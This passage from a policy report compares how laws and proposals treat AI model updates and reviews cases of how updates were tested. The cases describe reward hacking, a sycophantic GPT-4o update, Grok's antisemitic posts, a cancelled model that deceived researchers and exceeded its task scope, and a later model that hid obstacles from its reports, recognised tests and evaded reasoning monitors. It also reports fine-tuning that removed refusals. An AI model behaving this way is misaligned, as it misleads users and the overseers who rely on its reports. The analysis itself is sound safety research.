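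California had earlier considered a numerical rule for modified models in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the modified copy would have remained a derivative, and the original developer would still have had duties for it.

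New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law largely follows California's. It has the same trigger, a new or substantially modified model, and also lets the developer decide first whether a change is substantial. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and may eventually define "substantially modified" more precisely through regulations. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the Illinois law shares the other two laws' main elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

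### Three federal proposals

None of the main federal proposals is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. According to the sponsors' summary, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), a developer's duties depend on its size and can include model cards, independent audits, incident reports and "ongoing assessments".

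The phrase "ongoing assessments" could cover updated versions, but it doesn't specify when an assessment is due. A company might be audited once a year while its models change every month. If model cards are due only for new models, how much of the year's work the public sees depends on how "new model" is defined.

The newsletter Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). By then Representative Lori Trahan had produced a revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These descriptions do not make clear whether a point release would count as a new model under any of the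 three.

The definition of a new model matters most for MONITOR. If approval covers only the exact weights, every point release needs a new approval, even a patch that fixes a safety fault. If approval covers the model's name, a developer could change an approved model by any amount without seeking approval again. A workable rule needs something between the two, such as requiring new approval once a model differs from the last approved version by a set amount. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI draft would depend less on the definition, since they could examine an update that the company considered minor.

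### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Waiting periods concern what a company does with a new model in its own laboratories, while the laws above mostly concern models on sale. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" should not help to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make this period much longer. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, before it runs with no human intervention or understanding.

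Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it has promised not to use that model in research meant to make future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait over time, and interprets the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the pressure to keep up in the race.

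Neither wait creates a duty to test, so a company could keep the two-week promise without testing the model at all. But a wait gives testers time while the model can do less harm, and its length limits which tests they can finish. The EU's Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Fourteen calendar days contain only ten business days, while sixty contain more than 40.

Amodei also wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. This would come earlier than the EU's full process, which developers only have to finish before they put the model on the market.

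### Which version starts the clock

Under Anthropic's promise, the period starts when training ends. That date can be indefinite, because developers often continue to post-train a model after they start using it. It is also unclear whether "the frontier" means Anthropic's best model or the best model anyone has.

Both waiting periods apply only to large enough improvements, so trivial changes don't restart them. Amodei's 60 to 90 days apply to "significantly greater" capabilities, but the passage gives no baseline. If the baseline were the newest model already in use, a series of modest improvements might never trigger the wait, as could also happen under Anthropic's rule for Risk Reports.

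*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a more exact scheme. While a model is in training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints and sends an auditor a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. For a set number of days after sending the hash, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Wang suggests starting with 10 days and possibly rising to 90, because some problems in more capable models, such as those involving long tasks or groups of agents, take longer to appear.

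The scheme would run as follows for a developer that files a checkpoint every five days, with a ten-day wait:

| Day | Checkpoint filed | Newest checkpoint staff may use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Last model to complete its wait |
| 5 | B | Last model to complete its wait |
| 10 | C | A |
| 15 | D | B |
| 20 | E | C |

Each checkpoint has its own waiting period, so even a tiny change starts a new wait, but it does not restart the wait for earlier checkpoints. Staff are always ten days behind the newest filed version, however many versions the developer files. The developer can continue to train a checkpoint's weights during the wait. Wang considered blocking the next round of training as well but decided against it, partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

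A model family becomes subject to the scheme when one of its checkpoints exceeds a minimum level of capability and is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Releases that never had to wait do not change the baseline for this comparison, so a developer cannot avoid the rule through a series of small improvements. A developer that wrongly declared a family exempt would face a penalty.

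Once a model family is subject to the scheme, an urgent repair has to wait like any other change because it gives the model a new hash. Wang therefore lets the auditor release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, only to deal with a specific incident. The scheme also misses changes such as a new system prompt or browser, which leave the hash unchanged and so don't start a waiting period.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes another way to deal with small changes. A six-month lag could limit a company's AI research to models at least six months old, or to models no more capable than those it had six months ago. The second version would let the company repair an old model and use it the same day, but someone would have to measure whether the repair also made the model more capable.

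Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to sell a model should not trust that model with the more dangerous job of building the next one. The public version could have extra safeguards, as Fable does compared with Mythos.

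Public use would show problems that laboratory tests miss. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, Adam Yedidia (2026) supports the amendment but doubts that 90 days of public use without incident would prove much about a model's safety in AI research. That doubt seems right, because a model that helps customers write invoices has few chances to tamper with its successor's training data.

Patel's proposal also addresses a problem with laws that regulate the sale of models. *Beware delaying public deployment* objects to holding a model back from the public unless its developer also delays development and internal use. If a law makes release slow and expensive but does not restrict internal use, a company can get most of the benefit of a new model for its own research while the public can use only older ones.

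### How much time a wait would buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The estimate uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, who works there, published separate estimates for two earlier milestones.

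| Wait | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
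| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A simple equation shows how a wait can cause a delay longer than itself. Let x(t) be the research ability of a company's newest model on day t. Suppose that progress on any day is proportional to the ability of the newest model the company may use for research, which is d days old:

dx/dt = a · x(t − d)

Once growth has settled down, ability rises in proportion to e^(λt), where

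λ = a · e^(−λd)

If a is 0.01 per day and there is no wait, λ is also 0.01 and a tenfold gain takes 230 days. With a 60-day wait, λ falls to about 0.0067 and the same gain takes 344 days, or 114 days longer. A 14-day wait adds about 30 days. The value of a is invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is different. But the mechanism is general. With a wait, researchers always have an older assistant than they otherwise would, so they lose a little more time in each round of improvement.

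Gould and Bostock say the delay is so short mainly because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time.

The figure of 126 days is uncertain, because Lifland's numbers are medians of wide distributions. They also come from the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement with Gould and Bostock's is not independent confirmation. Lifland made the generous assumptions that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so companies could use small improvements at once, and the real delay would probably be shorter. But he would also let an agency extend the wait, which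 could lengthen the delay.

Critics who accept the estimates disagree about how to respond. Lifland calls waiting periods promising and would make them longer, but he would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström thinks the danger calls for stopping, and the inadequacy of the 14-day offer leaves him nearly speechless. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would reach the dangerous stage. Even if each wait halted all progress, six of them would add only 84 days.

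The case for a short wait is stronger when the aim is to secure time for safety testing. Testers reportedly had only days with o3, and a two-week hold would have given them at least a fixed minimum. For that purpose, the number of days before internal use matters more than the date of superintelligence.

### The government as a customer

Federal agencies have a more practical reason to care about updates, because a new version can fail at the work they bought the old one to do. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, addressed this in a contract clause for AI that took effect on 19 October 2026. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the clause's terms. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its normal purchasing rules, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

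Before a contractor replaces or discontinues a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor alongside the old version. The agency gets at least 30 calendar days to evaluate a major version and 15 for a minor one. It may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as configured for its users, including any filters and system prompt.

The contractor must also notify the agency within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that degrades the model's performance or truthfulness, or weakens its guardrails. The notice must explain the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found. This duty applies even if the model keeps its name.

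The seven days run from the discovery of the problem, so the agency may have used the worse version for months before then, and a contractor that does not test has little to report. The duty also covers only deterioration, so a version that became much better at hacking, with its guardrails intact, would not require a notice under this paragraph.

The length of the evaluation period depends on whether a version is major or minor, so GPT-6.1 Sol would presumably get only 15 days, even though it comes close to OpenAI's top model. Many contractors also resell models they do not control. If the developer retires such a model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

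Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" is a weak promise, and private customers may struggle to get even that. Still, the clause gives the customer a right to compare the two versions on its own work. A company that buys AI could ask for the same terms when it next renews its contract, without waiting for a law.

### One point release under every text

Suppose the developer of Heron 4 gives it more post-training and releases the result as Heron 4.1, with 1.7 times the effective compute. The new version does better on hacking tests and refuses one kind of dangerous chemistry question slightly less often. The developer has signed the EU's Code, earns more than $500 million a year and trained Heron with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sells the model in Europe, California and New York, supplies it directly to a federal agency, and wants to use it to help build Heron 5.

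| Text | Does Heron 4.1 count as new or changed? | Duty that follows | Who decides first | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Same model, probably with a material change | If the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, a full assessment and updated report before release | Developer, subject to the AI Office | In force; the Code is voluntary |
| EU test for modifying another company's model | Not applicable, because the developer is changing its own model | None | Modifying company | In force as guidance |
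| California's SB 53 | Only if "substantially modified" | Transparency report by the day of release | Developer, under its published framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Only if "substantially modified" | Similar report | Developer | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | Possibly a model card, audit or assessment | Unclear | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Possibly approval before release | Unclear | Bill |
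| SAFE AI Act | Unclear | Possibly examination by government evaluators | Unclear | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's proposal | Only if "significantly" more capable | 60 to 90 days before it helps build Heron 5 | Not settled | Proposal |
| Anthropic's promise, if Heron's developer copied it | Only if it advances the frontier | 14 days before such use | Developer | Voluntary experiment |
| Wang's scheme | Yes, if the Heron family is subject to it | 10 days or more of safety testing before other internal use | Developer, with a penalty for misclassification | Proposal |
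| Patel's amendment | Yes | 90 days of public use before it helps build Heron 5 | Date of release | Proposal |
| GSA clause | Yes, as a minor version | 15 days of side-by-side access, and a notice within seven days of finding the weaker refusals | Contractor | In force since 19 October 2026 |

Under the EU's Code, Heron 4.1's higher hacking scores would probably keep it from counting as similarly safe for cyberattacks, so outside evaluators would have to test that risk if the release needed a full assessment. The weaker chemistry refusals are easier to overlook because capability benchmarks don't measure them. A developer that ran only those benchmarks might declare the model similarly safe for chemical weapons, leave the weaker refusals out of its California report and have nothing to tell the federal agency. All three duties depend on testing that none of the texts specifies in detail.

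If a new system prompt caused the same regression, fewer rules would apply. The hash would stay the same, so Wang's clock would not start, and the developer could plausibly argue that it had not substantially modified the model under California's law. The EU's Code could still require a reassessment if the weaker refusals undermined the case for accepting the risk. The federal agency would be entitled to notice within a week, but only once the contractor found the problem.

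## Case reports: how actual updates were tested and what was missed

A duty to report regressions is useful only if someone finds them. For a few updates, developers or journalists have published enough detail to trace what the developer changed, which tests it ran and what those tests missed.

### Claude Opus 4.1: tested without a trigger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, 75 days after Opus 4, and described it as an incremental improvement in reasoning and instruction-following. Anthropic tested the model even though, by its own account, the update met neither of its triggers for a full assessment.

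Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the shorter programme. The company used only automated tests for dangerous capabilities. It left out expert red-teaming, trials that compare people working with and without the model, and tests that earlier models had maxed out. It arranged no new testing by government partners and relied on their results for Opus 4. It ran the single-request safeguard tests only in English. To check alignment, an auditor built on Opus 4 held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, based on 290 scenarios, to look for large unexpected shifts.

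Anthropic called its capability tests voluntary. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, agreed that the policy made both the tests and the card optional. That reading is slightly too generous to Anthropic, because one of the policy's triggers was a fourfold gain on automated tests, and Anthropic needed some test results to know that the model fell short of it.

Most results were reassuring. The model failed to safely handle 1.2% of harmful requests, down from 2.7%, and solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4. The bad news was about reward hacking, which means using a trick to meet a task's literal requirements, such as writing code that prints the expected answer without solving the problem.

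| Rate of reward hacking | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that invite cheating, graded by a classifier | 9% | 12% |
| The same tasks, graded by hidden tests | 13% | 14% |
| Impossible coding tasks, minimal instructions | 51% | 52% |
| Impossible coding tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 19% | 18% |
| Training environment 1 | 15% | 10% |
| Training environment 2 | 2% | 3% |

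Both columns have the same average, so a single summary score would have shown no change. Anthropic concluded from the separate tests that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use.

The 19% for Opus 4 is a correction. Anthropic had published 5% for that test in May and found the error in time for the addendum. If it had compared Opus 4.1 with the published figure, cheating would have seemed to rise from 5% to 18% when it had barely changed. An abbreviated retest saves money by reusing old results, and here one of them was too low by a factor of nearly four. Anthropic corrected the original card on 2 September, four weeks after publishing the right number in the addendum.

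No serious failure specific to Opus 4.1 seems to have come to light since. Anthropic kept testing its point releases but changed what it compared them with. In 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. But without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its own predecessor on most hacking tests, a gain that a comparison with Mythos Preview alone would have hidden.

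### GPT-4.1: no system card for a model below the frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers on 14 April 2025. OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-4o at programming and that paid graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. The company published no system card, so outsiders could not see which safety tests it had run. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

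Critics objected to both the decision and the precedent. The Wikipedia article *GPT 4.1* records Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI had done too little safety testing. It also mentions two teams that independently found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o. One was led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans, and the other was at SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Evans's team tested copies that it had fine-tuned on insecure code, so its result is weak evidence about the model OpenAI sold.

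OpenAI's argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities. It does not cover honesty or refusals, where the two teams were looking for problems. They also compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, the model that many customers would be replacing.

In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave everyone the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI's head of safety systems said GPT-4.1 raised substantial safety questions, but different ones from a frontier model's, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page of test results, and promised to publish its internal safety results more often. The page makes versions easier to compare but has no written argument about the remaining risk.

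### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model card that came late

Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. The release came without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, which led to a dispute about when the public should see the safety results.

Google labelled that version experimental. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, explains that the company publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, and keeps some safety findings for a separate audit. Critics told Fortune (2025) that the missing model card broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

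About three weeks after the launch, Google published a six-page model card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its information "meager". Fortune reported that Google called any suggestion it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller report once the final version was generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter again accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it stood by its process and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

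Google's reply was about testing, while most of the criticism was about publication, so both sides may have been right. A developer can test a model thoroughly and still not publish enough for outsiders to know that it did. But Google's rule is hard to defend as a guide to publication, because labeling a model experimental does not limit how many people use it. Google opened this model to all Gemini app users within a week.

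Waiting for the final version also leaves gaps when a model keeps changing. The model changed with the May and June previews, so a report on the final weights would not describe the one people had used in April.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT in early 2025, when 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI had already given it several major updates under the same name. For each one, engineers typically tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how one such update went wrong by making the model more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear.

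OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. It combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, several signals score each answer, and training makes answers with a high combined score more likely. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

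Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer higher, and two new signals score a flattering one higher. Each new signal gets 20% of the total weight.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score from each new signal | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Combined score with one new signal | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Combined score with both new signals | 0.68 | 0.72 |

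Honesty is still preferred when either signal is present alone. The preference flips only when both are present, so an engineer who tested each change separately would miss the problem.

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts that it runs before any user sees the model. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations and deception, but mainly to track progress. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

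OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users seemed to like the new version. However, the test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and the training had just begun to reward thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI could have foreseen that a model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test whether it pleased them by being useful or by flattering them.

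The only warning came from expert testers at OpenAI, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some of them felt that this one was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

That is clear in hindsight, but there is no public record of how often OpenAI's testers have doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. Their unease deserved far more weight than it got if such doubts are rare, but if they are common, blocking every update that testers doubt would stop many harmless ones.

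OpenAI expected a subtle change and did not announce the update in advance. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Users quickly noticed the change. The model praised bad ideas, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, and ChatGPT gave it.

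By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could restore that version because it still had the old weights and knew they were better. A developer loses this advantage if it compares a new version only with a benchmark score.

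OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later the company announced new launch rules:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, hallucination and personality, can block a launch even if the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process.
- Testers' impressions count for more in the final decision, and some updates may first go to volunteers.
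- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The update was treated as minor and received abbreviated testing, but a full assessment might also have missed its sycophancy. The full assessment, which OpenAI reserved for frontier models, added red-teaming and tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Red-teamers might have noticed the flattery, but the severe-risk tests would not have measured it. One quick test for sycophancy would probably have helped more than weeks of testing for weapons risks. Developers can now also replay past conversations with a new model to look for such changes before release.

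OpenAI's later documents show some progress on its promise to explain updates. On 3 October 2025, the company changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the new version with the one from August, came out on 27 October, 24 days after the update. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October 2026, the same day it moved its chat-latest alias to a new snapshot. The document covers jailbreaks, mental health, hallucinations and deception, although the update did not get a new version number.

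### Grok: new instructions, same weights

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly through its account on the social network X. Its behaviour changed abruptly twice in 2025 because of its instructions.

On 14 May Grok's account began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about other subjects. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had bypassed its review of prompt changes and altered the bot's prompt without authorisation so that it gave a particular response on a political topic. In response, xAI published Grok's system prompts, promised checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock.

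A software update caused the July incident. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI changed code that prepared Grok's input, which brought back a set of old instructions. These told Grok, among other things, not to worry about offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The next day, Grok produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI switched it off after about 16 hours.

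To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and observed how the answers changed. It could have run much the same experiment before release with little effort. The company apologised, deleted the old code, tested the repaired system and published the new prompt. It also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

If so, neither a compute trigger nor a hash of the weights would have detected the change, even though it made earlier tests of what the bot would say in public out of date overnight.

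A short test might still have missed the July problem if it had used only polite questions. One of the faulty instructions made Grok mirror the post it was answering, so the worst answers came in response to provocative posts. A useful retest would have sent such posts through the whole system, including the code that assembled the prompt. The May remedies did not prevent the July failure because they dealt mainly with employees who edited the prompt without permission, and the July change was an ordinary update.

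### GPT-6.1 Astra: a point release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a point release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its test results. The model was due to go into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in October, and was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

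OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). According to a summary by Davis (2026), OpenAI planned to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research.

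The evidence is weaker than for GPT-4o, because it comes from press reports and there appears to be no public system card. Still, the decision fits the rules that OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update. In April 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but seventeen months later it withheld a model from release because of bad deception results.

A developer that gave every 0.1 release only a capability check would have seen a clear improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra.

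### GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after news of the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and so at lower cost.

GPT-6.2 Astra received something close to a full assessment, despite the small change in version number. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological, chemical and hacking capabilities, the ability to improve AI systems, and safeguards, among other subjects. OpenAI placed the model at its Critical level for hacking, as it had GPT-6 Astra. It also concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. An abbreviated retest that carried over GPT-6 Astra's risk levels would have missed this change.

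GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. If a file is missing, for example, the model may submit a report that looks complete without saying that it never saw the file. This is a serious fault in an agent because the user has no reason to check for a problem the report omits.

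OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. The weights have not changed, so a customer who uses the model in other software presumably has to write similar instructions. A later edit to the Codex prompt could bring the problem back.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes the card's finding that the new models were easier to jailbreak in some tests, which led OpenAI to adjust which high-risk requests they refuse. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

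These last two findings make the similar alignment scores harder to interpret. Suppose both models misbehave in 5% of test runs, but the newer one recognises more of the tests and behaves well when it does. Its real rate of misbehaviour would then be higher than the older model's. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and concludes that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too strong, since the newer model may show more signs of awareness partly because it writes down suspicions that its predecessor left unstated. Still, similar scores alone do not show that the two models are equally safe.

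The older model's results were also an uncertain baseline. Six days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, found another regression before the launch, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The group asked the model for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused, unlike comparable early versions of previous models, including GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test.

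| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated candidates for launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The variants with all their safeguards on always refused these requests, so a test of the complete product would have missed the fault. SecureBio found it because it could test the model's own refusals separately from the classifiers. Those refusals matter when an attacker gets past the classifiers. SecureBio's assessment took 18 days, and the preliminary findings took only four, which suggests that a short outside test can be worthwhile if the testers have this kind of access.

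Changes just before a launch can still make earlier test results less informative about the released model. Some early reviewers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements to the model. If so, those reviewers' complaints are weak evidence about the released version. The same is true of favourable results, including safety results, from any version that OpenAI later changed.

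OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra, although both did worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting on their own work. The different decisions may be justified, since GPT-6.1 Astra also exceeded its authorised scope and its reporting may have been much worse. But without published figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell how large a regression has to be before OpenAI holds a model back.

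### Why these cases give no failure rate

The GPT-4o update showed that an update can be unsafe even when it does well in offline tests and trial users like it. The Grok incidents showed that a chatbot's behaviour can change even if its weights don't.

Calculating a failure rate would require a complete list of updates and a reliable way to find the ones that went wrong, and nobody outside the companies has either. The Future Society's collection of updates ends before any of these cases and leaves out silent updates.

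The missing failures are an even bigger problem. If N is the number of updates, p the share that cause a serious regression and d the share of those regressions that become public, the number of known failures is

known failures = N × p × d

Two known failures in a hypothetical 200 updates would mean a failure rate of 1% if every serious regression became public, or 10% if only one in ten did, and the public record is consistent with both.

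The value of d also depends on the kind of failure. Hundreds of millions of people could see that ChatGPT had started to flatter them, and Grok posted its answers in public. But a user whose agent doesn't mention that a file is missing may never find out, and someone who discovers that an update gives better help with a weapon has a strong reason not to report it. So the fact that none of these cases involves a dangerous capability that a developer missed is only weak evidence that developers rarely miss one.

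Successful tests are also hard to count. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became news because the company had planned a major launch, but a developer that finds a regression in an ordinary update and fixes it the same week has little reason to tell anyone. A count of public failures could therefore make testing look worse than it is, although failures that stay hidden have the opposite effect.

The cases are also weak evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once and described its explanation for the model's flattery as an early assessment. Outsiders cannot remove the thumbs-up signal and retrain the model to see whether the flattery disappears.

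## Controlled experiments on how small changes affect safety

In a controlled experiment, researchers make one change to a copy of a model, leave another copy unchanged, and give both the same tests. Outsiders could not do this with GPT-4o. Developers can measure the size of a change by the number of training examples, the computing power used, the share of the weights that change or the gain in capability, but none of these measures has predicted the effect on safety well in the experiments so far. Many retesting rules, however, assume that a small change to a model has a small effect on its safety.

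Most of the experiments use open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. These models are usually much smaller than frontier models.

### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

The best-known early result comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a study of fine-tuning, which is a short round of extra training on a chosen set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, another harmless collection, had a similar effect.

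Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples. Ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, more than three times the increase caused by thousands of harmless ones. A hundred raised it to 91.8%. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, while extra passes through the same data did not necessarily weaken it further.

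*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side routing mechanism that produces the model's refusals. This would explain why refusals are so fragile and why they can recover.

As part of routine maintenance, a developer may fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when this also makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. A developer that tested only the harmless questions would see an improvement whether or not this had happened.

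### Harmless updates that left safety scores nearly unchanged

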